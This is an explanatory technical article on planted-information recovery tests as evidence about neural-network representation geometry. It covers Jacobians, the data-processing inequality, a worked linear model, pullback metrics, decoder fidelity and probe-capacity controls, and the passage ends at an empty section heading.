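# Planted-information recovery tests as evidence about a model's representation geometry

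## What a planted-information test is and what it is asked to show

In a planted-information recovery test, an experimenter chooses a message at random, writes it into a neural network's internal state as a known change, lets the network continue computing, and tries to decode the message from a later state. The recovery rate is the share of messages, or of their bits, that the decoder gets right. Researchers can use these tests to find out which changes a network carries forward and which it loses, and so to learn about its representation geometry, meaning the lengths, angles and subspaces that describe how its internal vectors are arranged. If the decoder recovers messages along some directions and not others, the difference may come from the network or from the decoder, and much of the difficulty in interpreting these tests is determining which.

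Planted-information tests have no common name in the literature. They appear in work on probing, watermarking (hiding identifying marks in data), activation injection and how networks respond to disturbances, often for purposes other than measuring geometry.

### Activations, the residual stream and the Jacobian

A network computes in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, called activations, and produces another. A list of d numbers is a vector, an arrow with a length and a direction in d-dimensional space. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A few directions span a subspace, as two directions span a plane in three-dimensional space.

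Most current language models are transformers, a design in which every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own vector at every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes that vector as a residual stream, which is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its result back. Attention layers copy information from one token's stream to another's, while the remaining layers work on one token at a time. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The paper reports hints that some components do this by adding the negative of what they take in. The additive structure is convenient for experimenters, because adding their own vector to the stream is the same operation that every layer performs.

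The Jacobian predicts what becomes of a small addition. Write h for the stream before a layer and f(h) for the layer's contribution, so that the stream afterwards is h + f(h). Change h by a small vector δ, and the stream afterwards changes by approximately Jδ, where

J = I + ∂f/∂h.

The identity matrix I represents the copy of δ that passes straight through, and ∂f/∂h, a table of partial derivatives, represents the layer's response to δ. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes J exactly for each layer of models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, where J has up to 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The calculation uses a single token, so it leaves out anything attention would carry between tokens. A Jacobian is also accurate only near the state where it is computed, so a different sentence gives a different matrix, and the approximation fails when the addition is large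 enough.

### One bit from end to end

In a planted-information test, a rule called the encoder turns a message into a change to a vector. The experimenter applies this change at the planting site and runs the model. A decoder then guesses the message from the state at the reading site. The recovery rate is how often these guesses are correct over many trials, and it means little unless it is compared with the rate that blind guessing would produce.

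Suppose the message is one bit, chosen by a coin toss, and the vector at the planting site is (3, 4), which has length 5. The encoder adds a fifth of that length along the second axis for heads and subtracts it for tails. The second axis is the carrier direction, the strength is 0.2, and the altered vector is (3, 5) or (3, 3). Suppose also that the Jacobian of the layers between the planting and reading sites maps a change of (0, 1) to (0.5, 0), and that the state at the reading site would have been (2, 1) without the planted bit. It is now (2.5, 1) for heads and (1.5, 1) for tails. A decoder that checks whether the first number exceeds 2 recovers the bit every time. A decoder that measures along the original carrier direction gets 1 in both cases and scores 50%, no better than chance. The layers have halved the change and turned it through a right angle, so the second decoder misses a bit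 that is still fully recoverable.

Real states also vary with the input. If the first number ranges from 0 to 4 across sentences, a shift of half a unit is hard to detect, and the recovery rate falls between chance and 100%.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that includes every step in the chain. It used OLMo 3 32B, an open language model with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each token's vector.

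| Link | In the experiment of Rubin and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Message | A number from 1 to 9, picking out one sentence in a list of nine |
| Encoder | A direction, either random or derived from a concept word, scaled to four times the typical length of the stream's vectors |
| Planting site | Every token of the chosen sentence, just after layer 0 |
| Model | The layers that follow, with their weights unchanged |
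| Reading site | The last token of the prompt, after layer 24 |
| Decoder | A linear probe trained on 288 labelled trials |
| Recovery rate | 99.1% on new trials, where chance is 11.1% |

For each of the nine answers, the linear probe in this table computes a weighted sum of the activations, and it picks the answer with the largest sum. The planted information is which sentence receives the vector, since the same vector could mark any of them. The last token receives no planted vector, so any planted information the probe finds there has arrived through attention. At a strength of 4, the planted vector is much larger than the vector it is added to, which puts this experiment well outside the range where one would trust a Jacobian. Even an untrained network can pass this information on, since the same setting gave 37.2% with random weights.

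### How planting differs from probing

*Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) defines a probe as a supervised model that relates a network's activations to features defined independently of the network, such as the tense of a verb. In ordinary probing, the researcher collects activations from natural inputs, without planting a message, and checks how well the probe predicts the feature.

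Natural features are often correlated, so a probe can predict one by detecting another. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a probe that predicts a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Many words belong almost exclusively to one category, so the probe may be identifying the word and inferring the category from it. The accuracy alone doesn't show whether the network encodes grammatical category separately from word identity.

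A random message avoids this problem. A coin toss has no correlation with the words, the grammar or the speaker, so nothing in the undisturbed state can help a decoder guess it, and recovery above chance must come from the planting. This assumes that the decoder is tested on trials it was not trained on, since a flexible decoder can memorise, and that the set-up has no side channel. Both assumptions can be checked. When Rubin and colleagues shuffled the labels in the untrained network, accuracy fell to 11.3%, about chance. In a further experiment on untrained networks, they ran the probe where they had injected nothing and got accuracies of 11.5% and 10.9%. On a pretrained network, the same control gave accuracy that was too high, for reasons they could not find, and they drew no conclusion from that comparison about what training changes.

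The test is an intervention because the experimenter sets the message, whereas probing is only observational. If the states at the reading site differ systematically between heads and tails, the planting caused the difference.

Recovering a planted message does not show that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with an early planted-information experiment. They trained networks to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b, and inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the training strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe on the networks' string vectors still detected it well above chance. Detection was weaker in smaller networks, which did the main task just as accurately. Spare capacity seems to let a network carry information that serves no purpose in its task.

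### Three meanings of "preserves"

A claim that a model preserves a direction can mean that a change along it stays distinguishable later, that the change stays aligned with the original vector, or that later computation depends on it. In the coin-toss example, the bit stayed perfectly distinguishable while its alignment fell to zero.

In the strict mathematical sense, distinguishability is easy to achieve. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformer language models two different prompts lead, with probability one, to different final states, both at random initialisation and after any finite amount of training. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two prompts produced the same state. The theorem covers whole prompts, not vectors added midway, and it can fail under quantization, which rounds a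 model's numbers. Even when it holds, two states may differ by too little for any practical decoder to detect against other variation, so a useful claim of distinguishability has to specify the strength and the decoder.

Alignment is easier to measure. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added directions to the residual stream of a 12-layer model before layer three, at a tenth of the token positions, and measured the cosine between each direction and the change it produced at later layers. The cosine was 0.89 after one layer, 0.70 after three and 0.25 after nine. The original vector remains in the residual stream, but the layers add responses to it that are almost entirely orthogonal to it. Even 0.25 is large in a space of 768 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.04. The orthogonal response may also help a decoder, if it is consistent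 enough across inputs for the decoder to learn.

A direction can be intact in the residual stream without any later computation depending on it. Oskin wrote a direction at layer eight and installed a unit at layer ten that responds to it by promoting an unrelated word. The direction alone promoted the word by a factor of 1.1, the unit alone had no effect, and the two together promoted it by a factor of 3.5.

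Researchers usually test whether a trained model's own computation depends on a direction by deleting that direction from the state and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing a probe's direction flipped a model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% for a set of random features. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, got the opposite result in small models that match nested brackets. Their probes could decode nesting depth, but deleting the depth direction did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention to the one matching bracket reduced accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1.

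A null result like the one for nesting depth needs a further check, because deleting a direction may leave the information in place. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of a network that stores a value y twice, as (y, y), with a probe that uses the left-hand copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a newly trained probe can recover y exactly. Whether the model's accuracy collapses or stays the same depends only on which copy the later layers use. In every case Jiang tried, a refitted probe regained its original accuracy. But removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 0.03. Sharma and colleagues also found, by intervening inside the attention mechanism, that the depth and distance directions do help steer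 it.

As a test of dependence, planting gives only weak evidence about how a model works undisturbed, even when the planted message changes the model's output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found, across a wide range of methods, that interventions often push a state outside the range that natural inputs produce. Such states can activate pathways that are otherwise dormant. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) raises the same problem for interventions on subspaces, whose effect may be one that the network never produces by itself.

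### The data-processing inequality

A theorem from information theory limits what can happen along the chain. The data-processing inequality states that no processing, deterministic or random, can increase the information that a signal holds about its source. Write M for the message, X for the whole state just after planting, Y for the whole state at the reading site and M̂ for the decoder's guess. Each depends on M only through the one before it, so

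I(M; M̂) ≤ I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X).

The mutual information I(M; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about M. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and one bit if M is a coin toss whose result Y reveals. *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning* (2018) applies the inequality to a network layer by layer.

Therefore, if the decoder's guesses beat chance on new trials, information about the message must have been present at the reading site and survived every layer before it. A failed recovery does not show that the information was absent, because the left-hand inequality can be arbitrarily loose. Y may determine the message completely even when the decoder does no better than chance.

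It also follows that anything decodable late in a network was decodable earlier, given a good enough decoder. Being able to decode information at some stage therefore doesn't show that the stage computes it. Ivanova and colleagues mention that neuroscientists call this mistake "decoding from the retina", because objects may be decodable from the retina even though it does not recognise them.

Measured recovery can still rise from one layer to the next, because the score reflects what a restricted decoder can extract, not the mutual information itself. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) treat their scores for reconstructing a layer's input from its output as relative to the decoder. Where a layer really compressed its input, larger decoders kept improving the score. Direct estimates of mutual information have a similar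 problem. Spiridonov and colleagues cite an analysis of the image network VGG16 in which the data processing inequality held at every layer but one. The theorem has no exceptions, and *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) attributes apparent violations to the gap between estimates and true values.

The inequality applies only to whole states, not to the vector at a single token position. In the nine-sentence experiment, the last token's vector holds no information about the altered sentence just after layer 0 and nearly all of it at layer 24. The information was in the sentence's own tokens from the start, and attention moved it to the last token. Likewise, if the recovery rate at one position falls with depth, the message may only have moved to other positions.

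## A linear model worked through, where the right answer is known

Nobody knows in advance which directions a real network preserves, so there is no answer key for checking a recovery rate. A linear model small enough to solve by hand does have one. Let the state at the reading site be

h = Wz + n,

where z is the vector at the planting site, W is a fixed matrix and n is noise, an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate of h.

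Every matrix has a singular value decomposition. This consists of perpendicular unit vectors v₁, v₂, … at the input, perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂, … at the output, and non-negative numbers s₁, s₂, …, the singular values, such that

W vᵢ = sᵢ uᵢ.

W turns vᵢ to point along uᵢ and multiplies its length by sᵢ, the gain of that direction. Suppose z has four dimensions, with gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. The model then doubles a change along v₁, keeps the length of a change along v₂, halves one along v₃ and erases one along v₄. A sound test should reveal these four effects from recovery rates alone.

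For small changes, a network's Jacobian acts as W does in the linear model. In *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators*, Jeon, Lee and Lim (2026) use the same kind of linear Gaussian model and derive from its gains how many bits of a watermark can pass through a generator. Directions with zero gain cannot change the output, so they carry no information to a detector that has only the output.

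### The best decoder and its accuracy

The experimenter tosses a fair coin and adds +avᵢ to z for heads or −avᵢ for tails. The noise has standard deviation 1, so the strength a is the size of the planted change relative to the noise. Suppose for now that the decoder also receives the undisturbed z and can subtract Wz from h. What remains is

y = ±a sᵢ uᵢ + n.

Write m for a sᵢ uᵢ. The probability density of y is proportional to exp(−|y − m|²/2) after heads and to exp(−|y + m|²/2) after tails. The logarithm of the ratio between them is 2 m·y, so heads is the more probable answer exactly when m·y is positive. Since no decoder can do better than to pick the more probable answer every time, the best decoder measures y along uᵢ and takes the sign. That measurement is ±a sᵢ plus a single Gaussian number with standard deviation 1. The sign is right unless the noise exceeds a sᵢ in the wrong direction,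 which gives

accuracy = Φ(a sᵢ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below x.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Detection, coding, and decoding*, a chapter from Robert Gallager's 2006 course on digital communication, derives the same rule for a receiver picking a signal out of noise. It also shows two results that apply in this model. Noise perpendicular to the signal does not affect the best decision, however many dimensions it occupies, and the error rate depends only on the distance between the two possible signals, which here is 2a sᵢ. Adding avᵢ for heads and nothing for tails halves that distance, which lowers the accuracy along v₁ at a = 1 from 0.977 to 0.841. Recovery rates from the two designs are therefore not comparable at the same nominal strength.

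| Direction | Gain | Accuracy at a = 1 | Bits per trial at a = 1 | Accuracy at a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 2 | 0.977 | 0.84 | 1.00000 |
| v₂ | 1 | 0.841 | 0.37 | 0.99997 |
| v₃ | 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.11 | 0.977 |
| v₄ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The column of bits comes from the formula for a guess that is right with probability p and errs equally often on heads and tails:

bits = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

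An accuracy of 0.691 corresponds to about an eighth as much information as an accuracy of 0.977. For weak signals, the number of bits is roughly proportional to the square of the gain. These figures count only the information in the decoder's guess. The state y contains somewhat more, because a measurement far from zero is more reliable than one close to it. Along v₂, the state contains about 0.49 bits, compared with 0.37 in the guess.

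At a = 1, the accuracies rank the directions correctly, and the experimenter can recover the gains with sᵢ = Φ⁻¹(accuracy)/a. With 1,000 trials per direction, the standard error of each non-zero gain is below 0.1. At a = 4, the best decoder would probably make no mistakes along v₁ or v₂ in 1,000 trials, and a perfect score shows only that the gain is at least about 0.69 (with 95% confidence). With perfect scores on both, the experimenter cannot tell the direction that W doubles from the one it merely keeps. Even along v₃, accuracy is 0.977. Strong planting helps to establish whether a direction survives at all, but it removes most of the evidence about how well it survives.

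### A mixture of two directions

The experimenter in a real network does not know the singular vectors and will usually plant along mixtures of them. Take the equal mixture

d = (v₁ + v₄)/√2,

which has length 1. W erases the v₄ part and doubles the v₁ part, so Wd = √2 u₁, and the accuracy at a = 1 is Φ(√2) = 0.921. Half of the squared length of d has gone, yet d scores higher than v₂, which W passes on whole. Successful recovery along a direction shows that some component of it survives. It does not show that the whole direction does.

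The mixture e = (v₁ − v₄)/√2 is perpendicular to d and also scores 0.921. But W sends d and e to the same vector, so the model does not preserve the plane they span, despite the two high scores. Nothing at the reading site could show which of the two had carried the bit.

Planting information along d and e at once exposes the overlap. Suppose the experimenter tosses two coins and writes one result along d and the other along e, each at a = 1. When the coins agree, the contributions add up and a decoder gets both bits right 99.8% of the time. When they disagree, the contributions cancel and the reading site contains only noise. Averaged over the two cases, the accuracy for each bit falls to 0.749. If W had sent d and e to perpendicular outputs, each with gain √2, the accuracy for each bit would have stayed at 0.921.

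### The pullback metric

The accuracy formula extends to any unit vector d if the length of Wd takes the place of the singular value. The square of that length is dᵀWᵀWd, so

accuracy = Φ(a √(dᵀMd)), with M = WᵀW.

If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, or is correlated between coordinates, the formula keeps its form and M becomes WᵀΣ⁻¹W, where Σ is the noise covariance matrix. M is then the pullback metric. It measures a change at the planting site, where the experimenter chooses directions, by the size of the resulting change at the reading site relative to the noise.

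*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) uses this matrix, with the Jacobian in place of W, to compare models of vision. It defines a model's sensitivity to a small image distortion ε as √(εᵀMε), which measures how well an ideal observer could detect the distortion. The eigenvectors of M with the largest and smallest eigenvalues are the most and least detectable distortions. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino and colleagues, 2017) tested such predictions on people. According to Feather and colleagues, the models tested fitted a database of human image-quality ratings equally well, but their most and least detectable distortions were quite different, and also differed considerably in how severe they looked to people. Models with similar overall scores can therefore have very different pullback metrics.

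Measuring recovery along single directions gives only part of M. For two perpendicular unit directions p and q, the missing entry pᵀMq comes from also testing their mixture r = (p + q)/√2:

pᵀMq = rᵀMr − (pᵀMp + qᵀMq)/2.

In the previous example, d and e each have a squared gain of 2. Their mixture is v₁, with a squared gain of 4, so the missing entry is 4 − 2 = 2. In the plane of d and e, M therefore has a 2 in all four places. Its eigenvalues there are 4 and 0, so one direction in the plane survives and the perpendicular direction does not. If the mixture had also had a squared gain of 2, the missing entry would have been 0 and the whole plane would have survived, even though the results for d and e alone would have been the same.

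In k dimensions the complete matrix takes k(k + 1)/2 such measurements, which is 10 for the four-dimensional model and 295,296 for a network with 768 numbers in each vector. Researchers with access to a network's weights can compute M from the Jacobian instead. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this exactly for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model with 768-dimensional vectors. It computes G = JᵀHJ, where J is the Jacobian from a middle layer to the last and H describes how sensitive the model's next-token probabilities are to a change in the final vector. For a small change δ, the divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½ δᵀGδ. G was far larger in some directions than in others, with eigenvalues that fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred. Its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of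 G, was between 2% and 17% of the total number of directions, depending on the layer.

This inequality arises partly because Wang and colleagues defined G by what an observer could detect from the next-token predictions alone. A change that reaches the last layer intact but doesn't change the probability of any likely token has almost no weight in G, although a decoder reading the last layer's activations might recover it easily. Each reading site has its own pullback metric.

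### What optimal recovery leaves undetermined

Given M, one can calculate the best possible recovery rate along every direction. Given all those rates, one can calculate M. Neither is enough to determine W. Let Q be any rotation of the reading site and replace W by QW. Since QᵀQ is the identity matrix,

(QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW,

and M stays the same. One model might leave v₁ pointing the way it did at the planting site while another turns it through a right angle, and the best decoder would score 0.977 on both. Optimal recovery is therefore evidence about distinguishability and no evidence at all about alignment. The declining cosines that Oskin measured concern a property to which a perfect decoder's score is blind.

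Neuroscientists have met the same ambiguity in recordings from populations of neurons. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, point out that rotating all of a population's response patterns together preserves the distances between them, and therefore everything decodable under uniform noise, but can completely change what each neuron responds to. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, note that rotating or shifting a set of activations does not affect the accuracy of a linear decoder with an intercept and a standard penalty on large weights. The decoder learns rotated weights instead. To find where in the reading site a message arrived, an experimenter should therefore look at those weights, which estimate uᵢ, as well as at the score.

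In a nonlinear network, M is also a local quantity, like the Jacobian. Kriegeskorte and Wei show what local measurements miss by simulating two neurons and a line of 30 stimuli. They bend the line of responses into a curve and then fold it back on itself, keeping its length fixed. Each stimulus remains as easy to tell from its neighbours as before, so every local measurement stays the same. But stimuli on opposite sides of the fold are now close together and easily confused, which a test using small planted changes would not detect.

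### Recovery without noise

If the noise has standard deviation σ instead of 1, the accuracy is Φ(a sᵢ/σ). Doubling both W and σ does not change the accuracy, so recovery only measures gains relative to noise. As σ approaches zero, the accuracy approaches 100% for every gain above zero. Without noise, every invertible matrix allows perfect recovery along every direction, so the recovery rate cannot distinguish one invertible matrix from another.

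Language models come close to this case, since running the same prompt through the same weights normally gives the same activations. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely lead to different states, and built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the prompt exactly. SipIt recovers the tokens from left to right, at each position running the model on candidate tokens and keeping the one whose state matches the observed state. It needs the states at every position of a layer. Their theorem implies that the last token's state would be enough in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm for that to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also distinguishes whether a unique answer exists from how hard it is to compute, since exactly one text fits the states but finding it efficiently is difficult.

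In practice, experimenters usually do have a source of noise, because their decoders do not receive the undisturbed z. Suppose that z varies from input to input, with standard deviation c in every direction. This variation passes through W as well and appears along uᵢ with standard deviation c sᵢ. The best accuracy becomes

Φ(a sᵢ / √(1 + c²sᵢ²)).

With a = 1 and c = 1, the accuracies along v₁, v₂ and v₃ are 0.814, 0.760 and 0.673, much closer together than the original 0.977, 0.841 and 0.691, because a high gain amplifies the natural variation along with the planted bit. Without the Gaussian noise, the accuracy is Φ(a/c) for every gain above zero, which is no longer perfect but still provides no information about W.

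To learn about gains from recovery, an experimenter therefore needs noise that enters after the message has passed through the model, and must specify how much. Feather and colleagues assume such noise, adding a Gaussian term to the outputs of deterministic networks. Murphy (2026), in *Tracing Distinguishability Through Transformer Processing with Stochastic LayerNorm*, builds it into the network by adding random noise each time a layer reads the residual stream and retraining the model to reproduce the original's predictions despite it. Two states then count as similar to the extent that their noisy versions overlap. This creates a closely related network in which the distinguishability of two states is well defined. Murphy warns that it does not reveal a hidden probabilistic geometry in the original network, which has no such noise.

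One of Murphy's results allows a rough check of the linear model. He measures separation by the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. For two Gaussian clouds with unit noise it equals a²dᵀMd/2, so a projection should keep the same fraction of this distance as it keeps of the squared length. Projecting GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions onto 64 random ones should therefore keep 64/768, or 0.083, of the distance. Murphy found that random projections of this size kept around 0.1.

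### A misaligned decoder

So far the decoder has been the best one. Suppose instead that it measures y along a direction w at an angle θ to uᵢ. The planted change contributes only a sᵢ cos θ to this measurement, while the noise is as large as before, and the accuracy is

Φ(a sᵢ cos θ).

At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, and the accuracy along v₁ at a = 1 falls from 0.977 to 0.841, the same accuracy a perfect decoder gets along v₂. A direction that the model doubles therefore looks like one it leaves unchanged. More trials would not correct this, because they only make the estimate of 0.841 more precise. At 90 degrees the decoder is at chance. Beyond 90 degrees it is wrong more often than right, which is a sign that the information is present.

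The gain and the cosine appear in the formula only as a product, so scores from this decoder alone cannot separate them. In this model, the cosine is a natural measure of decoder fidelity. It equals the gain implied by the decoder's accuracy divided by the gain that the best decoder's accuracy would imply.

### What a bypass test repairs

A bypass test runs the decoder on a message that has not passed through the model. In the linear example, the experimenter plants ±avᵢ, skips W, adds the same amount of noise and decodes, so the true gain is 1. If the decoder is 60 degrees away from vᵢ, its accuracy at a = 1 is Φ(0.5) = 0.691, which implies a fidelity of 0.5. The accuracy through the model was 0.841, which implies an apparent gain of 1. Dividing this apparent gain by the fidelity of 0.5 gives the correct gain of 2.

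The division has to use the values of Φ⁻¹. Dividing the accuracies gives 1.22 and dividing their margins above chance gives 1.78, and neither is the gain. The correction is also unreliable for poor decoders. With a fidelity of 0.1, the bypass accuracy is 0.54, and after 1,000 trials the standard error of the fidelity is 0.04, or 40% of its value. If the decoder is at chance in both tests, the ratio is undefined and the bypass test shows only that the decoder is useless.

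The calculation assumes that the decoder errs equally at both sites, but W may well turn the carrier direction, which can make the errors differ. A decoder that points exactly along v₁ but is 60 degrees away from u₁ passes the bypass test with a fidelity of 1, so the experimenter concludes that the model's gain along v₁ is 1, half the true value. A decoder trained at the reading site might instead point exactly along u₁ and be 60 degrees away from v₁. Its fidelity on the bypass test is 0.5, so the corrected gain is 4, twice the true value. A bypass test reliably catches a decoder that fails everywhere, but it supports a numerical correction only if the experimenter has a separate reason to believe that the two errors match.

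The experimenter can instead inject the message directly at the reading site, along the direction in which it normally arrives. To estimate that direction, the experimenter averages the states after heads and after tails and subtracts one average from the other, which gives 2a sᵢ uᵢ plus an error that shrinks as trials accumulate. The decoder then receives the message along the same direction in both tests, and the bypass no longer depends on how W changes the carrier's direction.

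### Assumptions

Reading a recovery rate as a measurement of M relies on seven assumptions. The linear model shows what happens when each one fails.

- The message is independent of the input. Suppose the bit agrees with some easily readable feature of z in 80% of trials. A decoder that reads the feature scores 0.8 along v₄, where W erases everything.

- No route leads around the model. If a second copy of the bit, with amplitude 1 and unit noise, reaches the decoder by another path, the accuracy along v₄ is 0.841. The residual stream raises a related problem when the question is about what the layers themselves do. Layers that add nothing at all leave W equal to the identity matrix, so a gain of 1 is no evidence that their computations carried the message.

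- The strength is small enough for the linear approximation to hold. Suppose a network responds to a change x with tanh(x), which is close to x near zero and levels off at 1. Its true gain for small changes is 1. Planting at a = 4 produces a response of 0.999, and the inferred gain is 0.25. Language models also depart from linearity as the planted change grows.

- The experimenter states the noise, including its shape. If the noise along u₁ has a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1, the accuracy along v₁ at a = 1 is 0.691, the same as along v₃, although W is unchanged.

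- The decoder's error is comparable across directions. Training tends to violate this, since a decoder learns strong signals better than weak ones. Suppose the reading site has 4,096 dimensions and the decoder for each carrier is the difference between two averages, each over 1,000 training trials at a = 1. Its expected cosine with the right direction is about 0.81 for a gain of 2, 0.57 for a gain of 1 and 0.33 for a gain of 0.5. The apparent gains are then 1.63, 0.57 and 0.16, so that a true ratio of 4 between the strongest and the weakest looks like a ratio of almost 10.

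- The experimenter tests enough directions, and chooses them well. Random directions are a poor way to find differences in a large space, because each is a mixture of nearly everything. Take a model with 768 dimensions that keeps 76 of them at a gain of 1 and erases the other 692. A random direction retains about a tenth of its squared length. At a = 4 nearly all random directions score between 0.85 and 0.93, and a test on 20 of them would suggest a model that treats all directions much alike and loses little.

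- There are enough trials for the strength. Along v₃ at a = 1, an accuracy of 0.691 stands two standard errors clear of chance after about 27 trials. At a = 0.1 the accuracy is 0.520, and the same degree of certainty takes about 2,500. For weak signals, halving the strength quadruples the number of trials, which sets a practical limit on how far an experimenter can reduce it to stay within the linear range.

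## Decoders tested against known information

In the linear model, W and the noise determine the best decoder. An experimenter with a real network knows neither exactly and must choose or train a decoder. A weak decoder misses information that is present, while a powerful one may succeed more because of its own learning than because of what the network represents. Researchers who probe language models have argued about which error matters more, and in the process they developed several controls that also suit planted-information tests.

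### The dispute over probe capacity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can learn by memorising. Its probes predicted a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the word's vector in ELMo, a 2018 language model. The paper also set a control task, which gave every word in the vocabulary one fixed tag drawn at random, so "table" might always count as a past-tense verb. A probe can learn such labels only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

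A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was far better at memorising but hardly better at grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer lowered the control score to 80.6% and the real-task score by a tenth of a point. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, did not reliably increase selectivity.

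Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the opposite view, that one should always use the best-performing probe available. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a tag T and a representation R. A probe q that assigns probabilities to the tags gives a lower bound,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average surprisal on the correct tag. The gap between the two sides of the bound is the probe's error, so a better probe tightens the bound. Another objection to selectivity is that it penalises memorising, which is part of knowing a language.

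Pimentel and colleagues' results include a clear case in which a decoder's failure looks like missing information. They compared BERT, a transformer whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, with fastText, which gives each word a single vector. If every BERT vector is unique, it determines which word it stands for, so it cannot hold less information about the word's tag than the fastText vector does. Yet for Turkish, the estimated uncertainty about the tag was 0.36 bits given BERT's vector and 0.23 bits given fastText's. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the finite training data, even though they trained 50 deep probes for each estimate and kept the best.

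Their argument, taken to its limit, undermines probing altogether. BERT's vectors for a whole sentence contain exactly the same information as the sentence itself, so a perfect probe would measure a fact about language and nothing about BERT. They conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, but leave defining "easily" to future work.

Later papers blurred the contrast between the two positions. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls, so it gives little reason to prefer either position.

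*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on the control task. It ranked last among the probes compared on selectivity but first on the paper's other tests. The control task's random labels depend on word identity, which the representation also encodes, so success on them can come partly from the representation. The paper traces the conflicting rankings to the assumption behind control tasks that this success comes only from the probe.

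Control tasks remain in use, and recent ones shuffle labels in a way that preserves the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state will succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. Probes trained on the real labels still score higher than the control probes, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

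A planted message is independent of the words, so a decoder cannot recover it on new trials by memorising a table of words. An experimenter can therefore use a strong decoder without Hewitt and Liang's worry about memorisation. The concern of Pimentel and colleagues remains, because a failure to recover the message may still be due to the decoder.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class of decoders. Let V be the class, and let each decoder f in V assign probabilities to the possible values of Y after seeing X. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any member of V achieves,

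H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | X),

and the usable information is the reduction that seeing X brings,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

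Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between total and usable information with encrypted messages, which contain everything the plain text does but are useless to a reader who cannot decrypt them. A planted bit can be hidden in a similar way. Suppose the bit is m = +1 or −1, s is another random sign, and the state at the reading site is the pair (s, sm). Their product is m, so the state determines the bit. But logistic regression, the standard linear probe, can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half. The usable information is zero for this probe and one bit for a decoder that can multiply. If a later layer does the multiplication, the linear probe's usable information rises to one bit, although the total has not increased.

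The choice of decoder class therefore depends on the claim. An experimenter needs the strongest decoder available to argue that a network has lost a message, but a linear decoder is better for arguing that the message remains in a simple form. Success with a stronger decoder would be weaker evidence of that simplicity. More flexible classes also need more data. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information shrinks with the number of samples, but the bound is looser for these classes, which can overfit.

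### Reconstructing a layer's input

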